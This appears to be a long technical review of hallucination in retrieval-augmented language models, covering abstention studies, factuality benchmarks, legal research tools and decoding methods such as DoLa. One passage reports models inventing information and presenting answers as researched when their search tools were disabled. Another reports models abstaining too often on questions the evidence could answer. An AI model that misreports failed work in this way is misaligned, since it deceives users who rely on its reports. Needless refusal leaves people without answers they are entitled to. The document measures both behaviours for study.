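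Those answers were often right, though still unsupported, like the true claim about the bridge's designer. Joren and colleagues report that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the rater had judged the context insufficient. They think knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. In one case, the context listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, and the model had to supply the missing role. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. Rater errors also contributed. On the human-labelled cases, the models got only 8–23% right with insufficient context, although those questions were chosen to be hard.

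Abstaining whenever the rater finds the context insufficient would throw away the model's correct guesses. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was correct. They used logistic regression to estimate the risk of error from these two signals, and the system abstained when the risk was above a cutoff. An operator can raise the cutoff to answer more questions or lower it to make fewer mistakes. This method raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. The gains were largest on HotpotQA, and there were none for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model was right so rarely that the label added nothing. The method is designed to reduce false answers, so it can still let through a confident answer that the context doesn't support.

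Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues retrained Mistral 7B, an open model, on 2,000 questions, using "I don't know" as the answer to 400 that had insufficient context. On MuSiQue, abstentions fell from 11.8% of questions to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training on the correct answers alone eliminated abstention, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the other 1,600 examples, which trained the model to answer.

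### What newer models do

Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024. Later studies use different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they show that the problem persists. GPT-5 accepted most of the false premises in Suzgun and colleagues' 2026 news test, although it had the option to abstain. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which covers Japanese and English, reports that when the evidence was insufficient to answer a question, many models made plausible statements that it didn't support.

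Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same search engine and 1,884 difficult questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly and declined 4.4%, leaving 11.8% wrong. Claude 4.5 Opus declined more questions (16.9%) and got slightly fewer wrong (9.9%), but it also answered many fewer correctly (73.2%). The results don't show how often the search found enough evidence, so it's unclear how many abstentions were justified and how many were on questions the model could have answered.

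*LIT-RAGBench* measures how often models abstain when the evidence is sufficient. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, abstained on 12% of such questions. Claude showed a strong tendency to abstain too often. Smaller models such as Llama-3.1-8B also tended to abstain too often, probably because they couldn't work out the answer from the evidence, so a high abstention rate can come from poor reading as well as from caution.

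Definitions of abstention differ too. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also count a response as an abstention if it expresses high uncertainty or points out a flaw in the question. The same response could count as wrong under a stricter definition that requires the model to give no answer.

A single label for the whole context is also inadequate when a question has several parts. If a user asks when the Tessel Bridge opened and who designed it, the passage supplies only the year, so the model should give the year and say that the designer is missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests such questions part by part, because a model may need to answer one part and abstain on another.

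### Passages that come close

Models are especially likely to guess when a retrieved passage is related to the question but doesn't answer it. *CLADE* (2026) compared pages that didn't mention the answer at all with pages that gave only its general category. For example, a page might mention a bacterial pneumonia when the question asked which one. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page didn't mention the answer, but on 55.3% when the page gave only the category. Abstention also fell in two other models of similar size, from 45.0% to 18.1% for OLMo 2 and from 75.0% to 43.3% for Granite.

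Many of the extra answers were wrong. When a page named the exact answer, 84–95% of the models' answers were correct, compared with 46–59% when it gave only the category. In one pneumonia example, all five models in the study chose a specific bacterial type, with confidence scores as high as 1.00.

The questions with category-only pages were harder even without a page, which could explain part of the drop. *CLADE* therefore also compared each group with the same models answering from memory. Across the three small models, a silent page, one without any clue, raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, and a category-only page raised it by 14.7. Both kinds of page made the models more cautious, which counts against the idea that any context makes a model more confident. But a partial clue seems to be worse than none, since it raised abstention only about half as much.

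Useless passages seem to do less harm when the answer is also present. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages for each of 1,000 questions. The models' answers matched the reference exactly 56.9% of the time when the passages were good, and 54.9% of the time when the context was degraded but still contained the answer.

*Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) found a larger problem with the choice of passages. The study used 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry, and the ministry's expert replies. Kim and Lee built 12 systems by combining three retrieval methods, two rerankers and two answering models. Each search collected 200 passages of law, and the reranker chose 20 for the model to read. Systems whose search found more of the relevant laws gave worse answers, while systems whose reranker put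 the important laws nearer the top gave better ones.

Kim and Lee conclude that more context isn't always better. But their result is a correlation across three retrieval methods, which may differ in more than how many relevant laws they find. The answering model also never received most of the 200 passages. A search that finds more relevant laws may also return more near misses that get past the reranker, but the correlation can't show this. GPT-4o judged all the answers and wrote some of them, which adds another source of error.

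### When the passage contradicts the model's knowledge

A model's next word depends on both the passage and its parametric knowledge, which can favor different answers. Suppose a model is asked when the Tessel Bridge opened and, without a passage, assigns a logit of 3 to 1935 and 1 to 1932. A passage that says 1932 raises that year's logit by 3, to 4, which gives it a probability of 73%. But if the training texts had repeated 1935 often enough to give it a logit of 6, the same passage would bring 1932 to only 12%. Real models don't add the two influences this neatly, but the example shows why a model might follow a passage about an obscure bridge and override one about a famous bridge. Some decoding methods try to prevent this by amplifying the passage's effect on the logits.

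Following the passage is dangerous when the passage is false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested this by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, then shuffling the altered passage among four related passages that contained no answer. Only abstention counted as correct. Telling small models to abstain worked well when the answer was missing, but not when one passage gave a false answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports a similar result.

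Whether a model fails when it repeats a wrong answer from an altered passage depends on the standard. By Joren and colleagues' definition, the passage is sufficient context and the answer is a supported claim. Unless the change conflicts with the rest of the text, the model can detect it only by relying on its parametric knowledge over the document. The same preference causes errors when the document is right, as sometimes happened in Suzgun and colleagues' news test. Instructions to rely on the documents and to reject false ones therefore conflict, unless the model can identify when its own knowledge is more reliable than the source.

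When the retrieved passages contradict each other, a model can detect the conflict without relying on its own knowledge. Even so, models often answer when they should abstain, according to a 2026 benchmark described in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. The benchmark grades evidence on five levels, including one for partial support that still lets a reader infer an answer.

### Errors with a single document

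Giving a model one document and asking it to write only from that text eliminates the search step. The document normally contains everything the model needs, so the error rate is close to the formula's P(misuses it). Two public leaderboards measure this error rate and report very different numbers.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, and instructs them to use only the article and infer nothing. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When Vectara launched this version of the leaderboard in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%.

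The stronger models may score poorly because they draw inferences, and the prompt forbids even correct ones. The detector may also contribute, because HHEM makes errors and may handle some writing styles better than others. Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The rate excludes articles that a model refused to summarise, although Vectara publishes the share that each model summarised.

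Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, proposed FaithJudge, a language model that assesses a new summary using several other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. They report that it works better than the original leaderboard's detector. It needs human annotations for every article, so it is harder to apply to a new collection.

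Google's FACTS Grounding, part of the leaderboard by Cheng and colleagues, covers question answering and rewriting as well as summarization. Documents run up to 32,000 tokens, and the tasks call for long responses. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge each response. A response fails if any informative claim has no basis in the prompt, or if the response is too vague to meet the user's request. The vagueness rule stops models from scoring well by writing very little.

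Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on Google's FACTS test in December 2025, with 74.2% of responses passing. GPT-5 passed 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate was 31.0% on FACTS and 13.6% on Vectara's leaderboard. Long responses give a model more chances to make an unsupported claim, and FACTS also fails evasive responses, so the higher rate doesn't mean the model reads documents worse on FACTS. All these figures are about a year old and predate the current models.

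The FACTS judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, of which people had accepted 252 and rejected 68. The published scores imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 bad responses but also rejected 69 good ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and rejected 42 good ones. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than GPT-5 (72%) or Gemini (76%), but would have caught no errors. On average, the two judges rejected 30% of the responses, while people rejected 21%, so the leaderboard may overstate how often models fail, at least on responses like these.

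### Losing detail in long inputs

Vectara found that error rates generally rose with the length of the article. Attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, may partly explain this. At each step, attention gives every token in the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The model calculates them from scores, the same way it turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the token with the needed figure has a score of 6 and all the others have 0. Among 300 other tokens, it gets 57% of the weight. Among 32,000, it gets about 1%. Models run many such calculations in parallel and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so they can still find the figure in a longer input, but it is harder.

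Models also make less use of information in the middle of the input than of information near the beginning or end, a known problem that Joren and colleagues refer to as "lost in the middle".

Longer summaries may explain some or all of the rise in errors that Vectara found on long articles. The prompt lets a summary run to 20% of the article's length, so a longer article allows more claims, and one unsupported claim can be enough to fail the whole summary. Error rates per claim would show how much of the rise comes from models reading long articles less accurately. Articles that Vectara classed as complex, such as a technical manual for a processor, also led to more errors than simple ones.

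Retrieving more text may not provide more evidence. When Joren and colleagues raised the context limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, the share of questions with sufficient context rose modestly. Raising it further to 10,000 made almost no difference.

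## How much retrieval reduces fabrication in practice

A system with retrieval can search badly or misuse what it finds, so measuring how many errors retrieval removes requires comparing the final output of systems with and without it. In an early comparison, *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff et al., 2021) tested chatbots that looked up Wikipedia passages before replying against one that relied on what it had learned in training. Human raters found hallucinated facts in about two-thirds of the replies without retrieval and in less than a quarter of the replies with it.

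The conversations were about topics that Wikipedia covers, so the evidence was usually available. Current models can also produce far more correct facts without searching than the small models of 2021 could. Retrieval could therefore reduce fabrication by less now, at least on well-known subjects.

### The same model with browsing on and off

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it tested several models with and without web access and described the method in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests. The prompts came from two public sets, FActScore for biographies and LongFact for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. OpenAI's older model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then looked the claims up on the web, ten at a time, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

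The table gives the error rate per claim, first with browsing off and then with browsing on.

| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

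Averaged over the three columns, browsing removed about 60% of the errors for the first three models and 75% for o4-mini. Most of the gain came from biographies, which are full of dates and jobs that few training texts mention. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that models will get such facts wrong when they answer from memory. Browsing helped much less with concepts, and o4-mini made slightly more errors about them when it could browse.

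In OpenAI's tests, the choice of model mattered as much as browsing. GPT-5 thinking had an average error rate of 2.1% without browsing, while o3 averaged 5.1% with it.

These rates measure factuality rather than support. A claim passed if o3 found it true on the web, whether or not the graded model had read a page that backed it. Because o3 searches the same web as the models it grades, a page that misled a model could also mislead o3. The biography scores can't be compared with the 58% that Min and colleagues reported for ChatGPT, because their annotators accepted only what Wikipedia supported.

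Real questions are harder than these public sets. On prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5 thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The automatic grader used to check the claims agreed with human assessors on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the assessors did, but disagreement on 25% of claims is high when the measured error rates are around 5%.

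OpenAI did not publish matching figures for those prompts with browsing turned off. According to a Mashable article, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), the average hallucination rate of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a later model in the same series, fell from 10.9% to 5.8% with web access. This 47% reduction is somewhat smaller than on the public sets. The article doesn't define the rate.

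OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a much lower figure for the same model: under 1% with browsing in each of five domains, including law, finance and news. The two figures probably measure different things. OpenAI measures both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one major error, and its *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that the first is far lower. GPT-5 thinking's responses averaged seven or eight claims. At that length, if each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of error, about 6% of responses would contain one.

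OpenAI's main factuality tests from the summer of 2026 no longer isolate the effect of browsing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both describe a test on old conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. For a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) adds two sets of prompts, one that calls for many facts and one of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. On all three sets, the model made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced in ChatGPT. Models are clearly still improving, but better search, better reading and better parametric knowledge could each account for some of the improvement. The tests also don't show how often ordinary answers are wrong, because OpenAI chose prompts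 on which models were likely to fail.

Giving a model a search tool also creates a new kind of unsupported claim, because the search can fail and the model can still present its answer as researched. OpenAI tested how GPT-5 handles broken tools by disabling those a task required or making them return error codes. Earlier models sometimes invented the missing information. The rate of deceptive responses was 61% for o3, 11% for GPT-5 thinking and, later, 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a simpler test, which counts how often the model fails to mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this more than ten times as often as Astra.

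### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said that retrieval let its legal research tool avoid hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims by putting more than 200 legal questions to the companies' products and to GPT-4 without retrieval. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support its claim.

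Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4 on 43%. Retrieval from a professional database therefore seems to help, but the products may differ from plain GPT-4 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

Both companies disputed what the results meant. Thomson Reuters said the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on the kinds of questions customers ask, but outsiders could not check those tests. Magesh and colleagues had deliberately included difficult questions and some with false premises, so both results could be right for the questions each used. LexisNexis said it had never promised perfect answers, only that the linked citations would be real. However, an answer can link to a real case and still misstate what the court held.

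### Long answers that must cite their sources

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured invented sources and misreported sources separately. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues. The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. A typical medical question asks how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer and what some of their targets are.

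After the tested model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In the first three fields, an automatic judge extracts claims that come with a reference. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of web search and opens the most promising sources, including PDF files. It selects the relevant blocks of text, up to about 1,500 words, and checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it contains the claimed content. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

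Programming answers rarely have sources to cite, so a judge reads each answer as a whole. An answer fails if it tries to install or import a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or gives a real function invented settings.

To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field. They tested two models, each with and without search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of answers that failed.

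| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and reduced it by 29% for GPT-5.2 thinking. The rates without search are very high partly because the test requires models to recall exact sources from memory, which is much harder than recalling the facts. In ordinary use, a model without search can answer correctly without citing anything.

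Search did not help everywhere. With it, GPT-5.2 thinking did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus did slightly worse on programming, but neither difference is large enough to show that search did harm. On the same legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so a two-point change is weak evidence of an effect. Search may have shown no clear benefit on the legal questions because many come from bar exams and test rules found in many textbooks, such as when testimony is admissible. The models probably knew most of these rules already, and looking up a rule doesn't ensure that a model applies it correctly. On programming, the two models' results went in opposite directions. Search can confirm that a function exists, but only when the model uses it to check.

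The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content decisions. SAFE, the checker that Wei and colleagues built, matched 81.8% of the content decisions. It uses only the snippets on a results page, so it can miss evidence deep in a document. The two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so some cases are hard for people as well.

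A judge with 88% accuracy can distort low rates considerably. If it wrongly failed 12% of the good claims and passed 12% of the bad ones, it would report a true rate of 24% as 30%, but a true rate of 53% as 52%. Such errors would make Opus with search look worse than it is and would hardly change the result for GPT-5.2 thinking on research questions. They can't explain the large drops after search was switched on.

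### Real sources that don't back the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report failed references and failed content separately. Search reduced Opus's failed-reference rate from 38.6% to 7.0% and its failed-content rate from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 thinking, the failed-reference rate fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the failed-content rate fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The two kinds of failure overlap, since a claim with an invented source normally fails on content too. Subtracting the rate of failed references from the overall failure rate gives the rate of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

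| Research questions | Reference fails | Real source, claim not in it | Claim backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

For GPT-5.2 thinking, search nearly doubled the share of claims that the cited source supports, but the share citing a real source that doesn't support them hardly changed. Search replaced many invented references with real ones, but much of what the model attributed to those real works was still not in them. For Opus, search raised the first share and lowered the second.

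Search leaves fewer unsupported claims, but those that remain are harder for a reader to notice because most cite a real work. A reader who checked only that each cited work exists would catch 37% of the unsupported claims GPT-5.2 thinking makes without search and 12% of those it makes with search. For Opus, the figure falls from 46% to 24%.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often can't read what they cite. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the tested models could not open PDFs from their search results. A model that can't open a paper has only the title and perhaps an abstract, so it fills in the details from memory or by guessing. The judge can open the PDF, so it finds the mismatch. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers and Opus more encyclopedia pages, which are easier to read in full. That would explain at least part of the gap between them. If this explanation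 is right, better document access should remove many of these errors, and results from late 2025 may already overstate the problem for newer systems.

Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next. In fields that required citations, error rates rose during the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. The model's input includes its earlier answers, so a reference invented in the first turn becomes part of the text it works from in the second. In programming, the error rate fell over the conversation, probably because the requests shifted from building something broad to fixing one function.

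The systems in this benchmark differ in more than whether they search. Without search, the average failure rate ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 thinking to 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, a very small model. Reasoning before answering usually lowered the failure rate, but more reasoning did not always lower it further, probably because models that reasoned longer also wrote longer answers and cited more works. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 920 different references at high effort and 647 with reasoning switched off.

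### Why short answers look nearly solved

On short factual questions, search removes most errors. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly without the web. Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% correct for the same model with web search, and 90% for a search version of the older GPT-4o. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves very little room for improvement.

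Google's FACTS leaderboard shows a similar effect across companies. On its test of factual questions without search, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%, as listed in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. On its search test, GPT-5 scored 77.7%, and the gap between the best and worst of the three models was 11 points, compared with 46 without search. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison isn't exact.

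A SimpleQA question is nearly ideal for search because it asks for one fact with one indisputable answer, and the question itself makes a good query. Once the right page is in the context, the model only has to copy a name or a date. A long answer contains many claims that the question doesn't specify, and each needs its own evidence. A search for "protein kinase inhibitors" will find a good overview, but it may not contain the particular target or side effect that the model mentions. If each claim failed independently at the measured rate, even Opus with search would produce five backed claims in a row only about 17% of the time on research questions.

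Length alone doesn't explain the errors, since GPT-5 thinking's error rate on LongFact was only about 1% without search. Its error rate was low because those questions concern subjects that many websites describe. Fan and colleagues think the difficulty depends on where the information appears. The title of a paper or the name of a programming function appears on many web pages, but the paper's detailed findings and the function's exact behavior may appear only in the full text or the documentation. A model can therefore name a real source, or find it quickly, without having read the relevant part.

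An experiment by Fan and colleagues supports this. They asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. They suggest that real items leave enough traces in the training text to prompt a guess, but too few to make it reliable.

The tests also apply different standards. SimpleQA accepts an answer that matches the reference, whatever its source, while HalluHard fails a true claim if the cited work doesn't contain it. This probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.2 thinking's error rates with search, which were below 1% on legal and regulatory prompts in OpenAI's test and 35.6% on HalluHard's legal questions. OpenAI counted factual errors on prompts from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while HalluHard used difficult questions and counted claims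 that the cited source didn't support. A user who wants a correct answer to an everyday question should expect an error rate closer to the first figure, and a lawyer who intends to cite the source in court should expect one closer to the second.

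## Decoding methods that favour the model's own knowledge

Retrieval helps only when a search finds the right document. Some researchers have instead changed how the system picks each token, without changing the model's input. They assume that the model often has the right fact in its parametric knowledge but that ordinary decoding fails to produce it. If so, a better rule for picking tokens could reduce false claims with almost no extra computation. It would improve only factuality, because the answer would still lack a source that a reader could check.

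### Random choices and broken facts

A setting called temperature controls the randomness of sampling. The program divides every logit by the temperature before it calculates probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the three possible years in the earlier bridge example keep their probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 these become 87%, 12% and 2%, and at 2 they become 51%, 31% and 19%. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, removes unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws only from that group. With p = 0.9 and the original probabilities, the first two years stay because they add up to 91%, and the third can never appear.

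Choosing tokens at random makes text more varied, but one wrong token can make a sentence false. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters continue thousands of sentences. They measured the share of named entities in the continuations, such as people and places, that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. In the largest model, this share was 33% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 21% with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding often produced text that looped, with a repetition rate of 33% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 0.2% for nucleus sampling.

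Lee and colleagues suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no error yet and could continue in many ways. Once the model has written those words, only a few continuations are true, and a random draw can easily miss them. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks p as the sentence goes on and resets it when a new sentence begins. For the t-th token of a sentence,

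p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is its minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, p falls to 0.35 by the tenth token and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth token on. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these settings reduced the error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding, with a repetition rate of only 7.1%. When Lee and colleagues compared settings that gave equally varied text, factual-nucleus sampling also made fewer errors than ordinary nucleus sampling with a smaller fixed p. This supports the idea that it matters where the randomness occurs as well as how much there is. Newer models seem less sensitive to such settings, since Fan and colleagues found that temperature hardly mattered on HalluHard.

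Many errors remain even when decoding involves no randomness. Under greedy decoding, the 530-billion-parameter model named Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film "The Best of Me". The author is Nicholas Sparks, but the model gave the wrong name a higher probability. To correct such an error, a decoding rule has to choose a token that the model ranks lower.

### Subtracting a weaker model

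Contrastive decoding does this by comparing two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed it to make text more fluent and coherent, and others later applied it to facts. A large model serves as the "expert" and a small one as the "amateur". *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small as a typical pair. Both models learn common phrases and bad habits such as repetition, so subtracting the amateur's prediction should leave more of what only the expert has learned. The score of a token x is

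score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

The method excludes implausible tokens and applies this score only to the rest. A token is plausible if p_expert(x) is at least α times the probability of the expert's top token.

### DoLa: using an early layer as the amateur

A language model has dozens of layers. Each layer revises a vector for every position in the text and passes it on, and normally the program turns only the last layer's vector into logits. *DoLa* (short for "decoding by contrasting layers"; Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier layer of the same model as the amateur, so it didn't need a second model.

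Chuang and colleagues got the idea from watching how predictions change across the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, an open model. They asked it who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and when. Its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words like "was" and words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. This suggested that late layers add factual knowledge and that an early layer's prediction is plausible but less factual.

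Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Washington State is". DoLa converts the vectors of several earlier layers into predictions, using the same final step as for the last layer. Two of those layers and the last one give these probabilities:

| | Seattle | Olympia | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Layer 24 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Last layer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
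| Last layer ÷ layer 10 | 1.11 | 4.0 | |

DoLa then picks the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last one. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average,

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

If "all other words" counts as a single word, the divergence from the last layer is 0.109 for layer 10 and 0.004 for layer 24, so DoLa picks layer 10. It chooses a layer again at every token.

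Next, DoLa subtracts the early layer's log probability from the last layer's, which amounts to dividing the probabilities. The ratio is 1.11 for Seattle and 4.0 for Olympia, so the model writes "Olympia", although the last layer gave Seattle the higher probability. Scaled to add up to 1, the ratios give Olympia 78% and Seattle 22%. The 78% reflects only how much the prediction changed between the two layers, so it is not a better estimate of the chance that Olympia is right.

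With α = 0.1, the plausibility limit admits only words with a probability of at least 0.05 in the last layer. Without the limit, an absurd word with a probability of 0.001 in the last layer and 0.00001 in the early one would have a ratio of 100 and be chosen. The limit also helps when the next word is easy to predict. If "the" has a probability of 0.98 in the last layer and 0.97 in the early one, its ratio is barely above 1, but DoLa still chooses it because no other word passes the limit.

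The same arithmetic can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the question is about the state's largest city, which is Seattle, and the layers give Spokane the probabilities that Olympia had above. The ratios are again 1.11 for Seattle and 4.0 for Spokane, so DoLa outputs "Spokane". Words near the plausibility limit are a particular risk. A word whose probability rises from 0.005 to just 0.06 in the last layer has a ratio of 12, so DoLa would choose it over both cities.

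DoLa therefore depends on true answers gaining more probability between the two layers than false ones do, which doesn't always happen. Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, tracked Qwen3-14B's predictions on a question from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The true answer led in every layer until the last, where a false one overtook it. Dividing by an early layer's probabilities would make that error worse.

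### What the original tests showed

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Some of the tests used multiple-choice questions, where the model scores ready-made answers instead of writing its own. MC1 is the share of questions on which a true answer gets the highest score. MC2 converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and measures how much goes to true answers. DoLa raised MC1 from 25.6 to 32.2 on the 7B model, but only from 30.8 to 31.1 on the 65B model, and lowered it slightly on the 33B model. MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points on all four models.

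MC2 can rise even when the top-ranked answer stays the same. Suppose a false answer has 0.7 of the probability and three true answers have 0.1 each, so MC2 is 0.3. If a new scoring rule shifts these to 0.4 for the false answer and 0.2 for each true one, MC2 doubles to 0.6, but the false answer still ranks first. Contrasting layers changes the scale of the scores, which may explain some of the MC2 gain. MC1 is closer to what a user would notice, because it measures how often the correct answer ranks first.

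Chuang and colleagues also had the models write their own answers, which a trained version of GPT-3 rated. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so the table uses the published rates for that reply and for all truthful answers to divide the results into three outcomes. It gives the share of questions for each, first with ordinary decoding and then with DoLa.

| Model | "I have no comment" | True answer | False answer |
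|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2.9% → 0.6% | 27.5% → 41.5% | 69.6% → 57.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 6.7% → 2.1% | 32.1% → 46.7% | 61.2% → 51.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | 38.1% → 8.2% | 24.4% → 48.2% | 37.5% → 43.6% |
| LLaMA-65B | 19.1% → 4.8% | 31.1% → 49.5% | 49.8% → 45.7% |

DoLa produced many more true answers in every model. But it also made the models abstain less, and the 33B model gave more false answers than with ordinary decoding. That model's answer to a question about the effects of red shoes was "I have no comment" with ordinary decoding. With DoLa, its answer was that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the rater marked as false.

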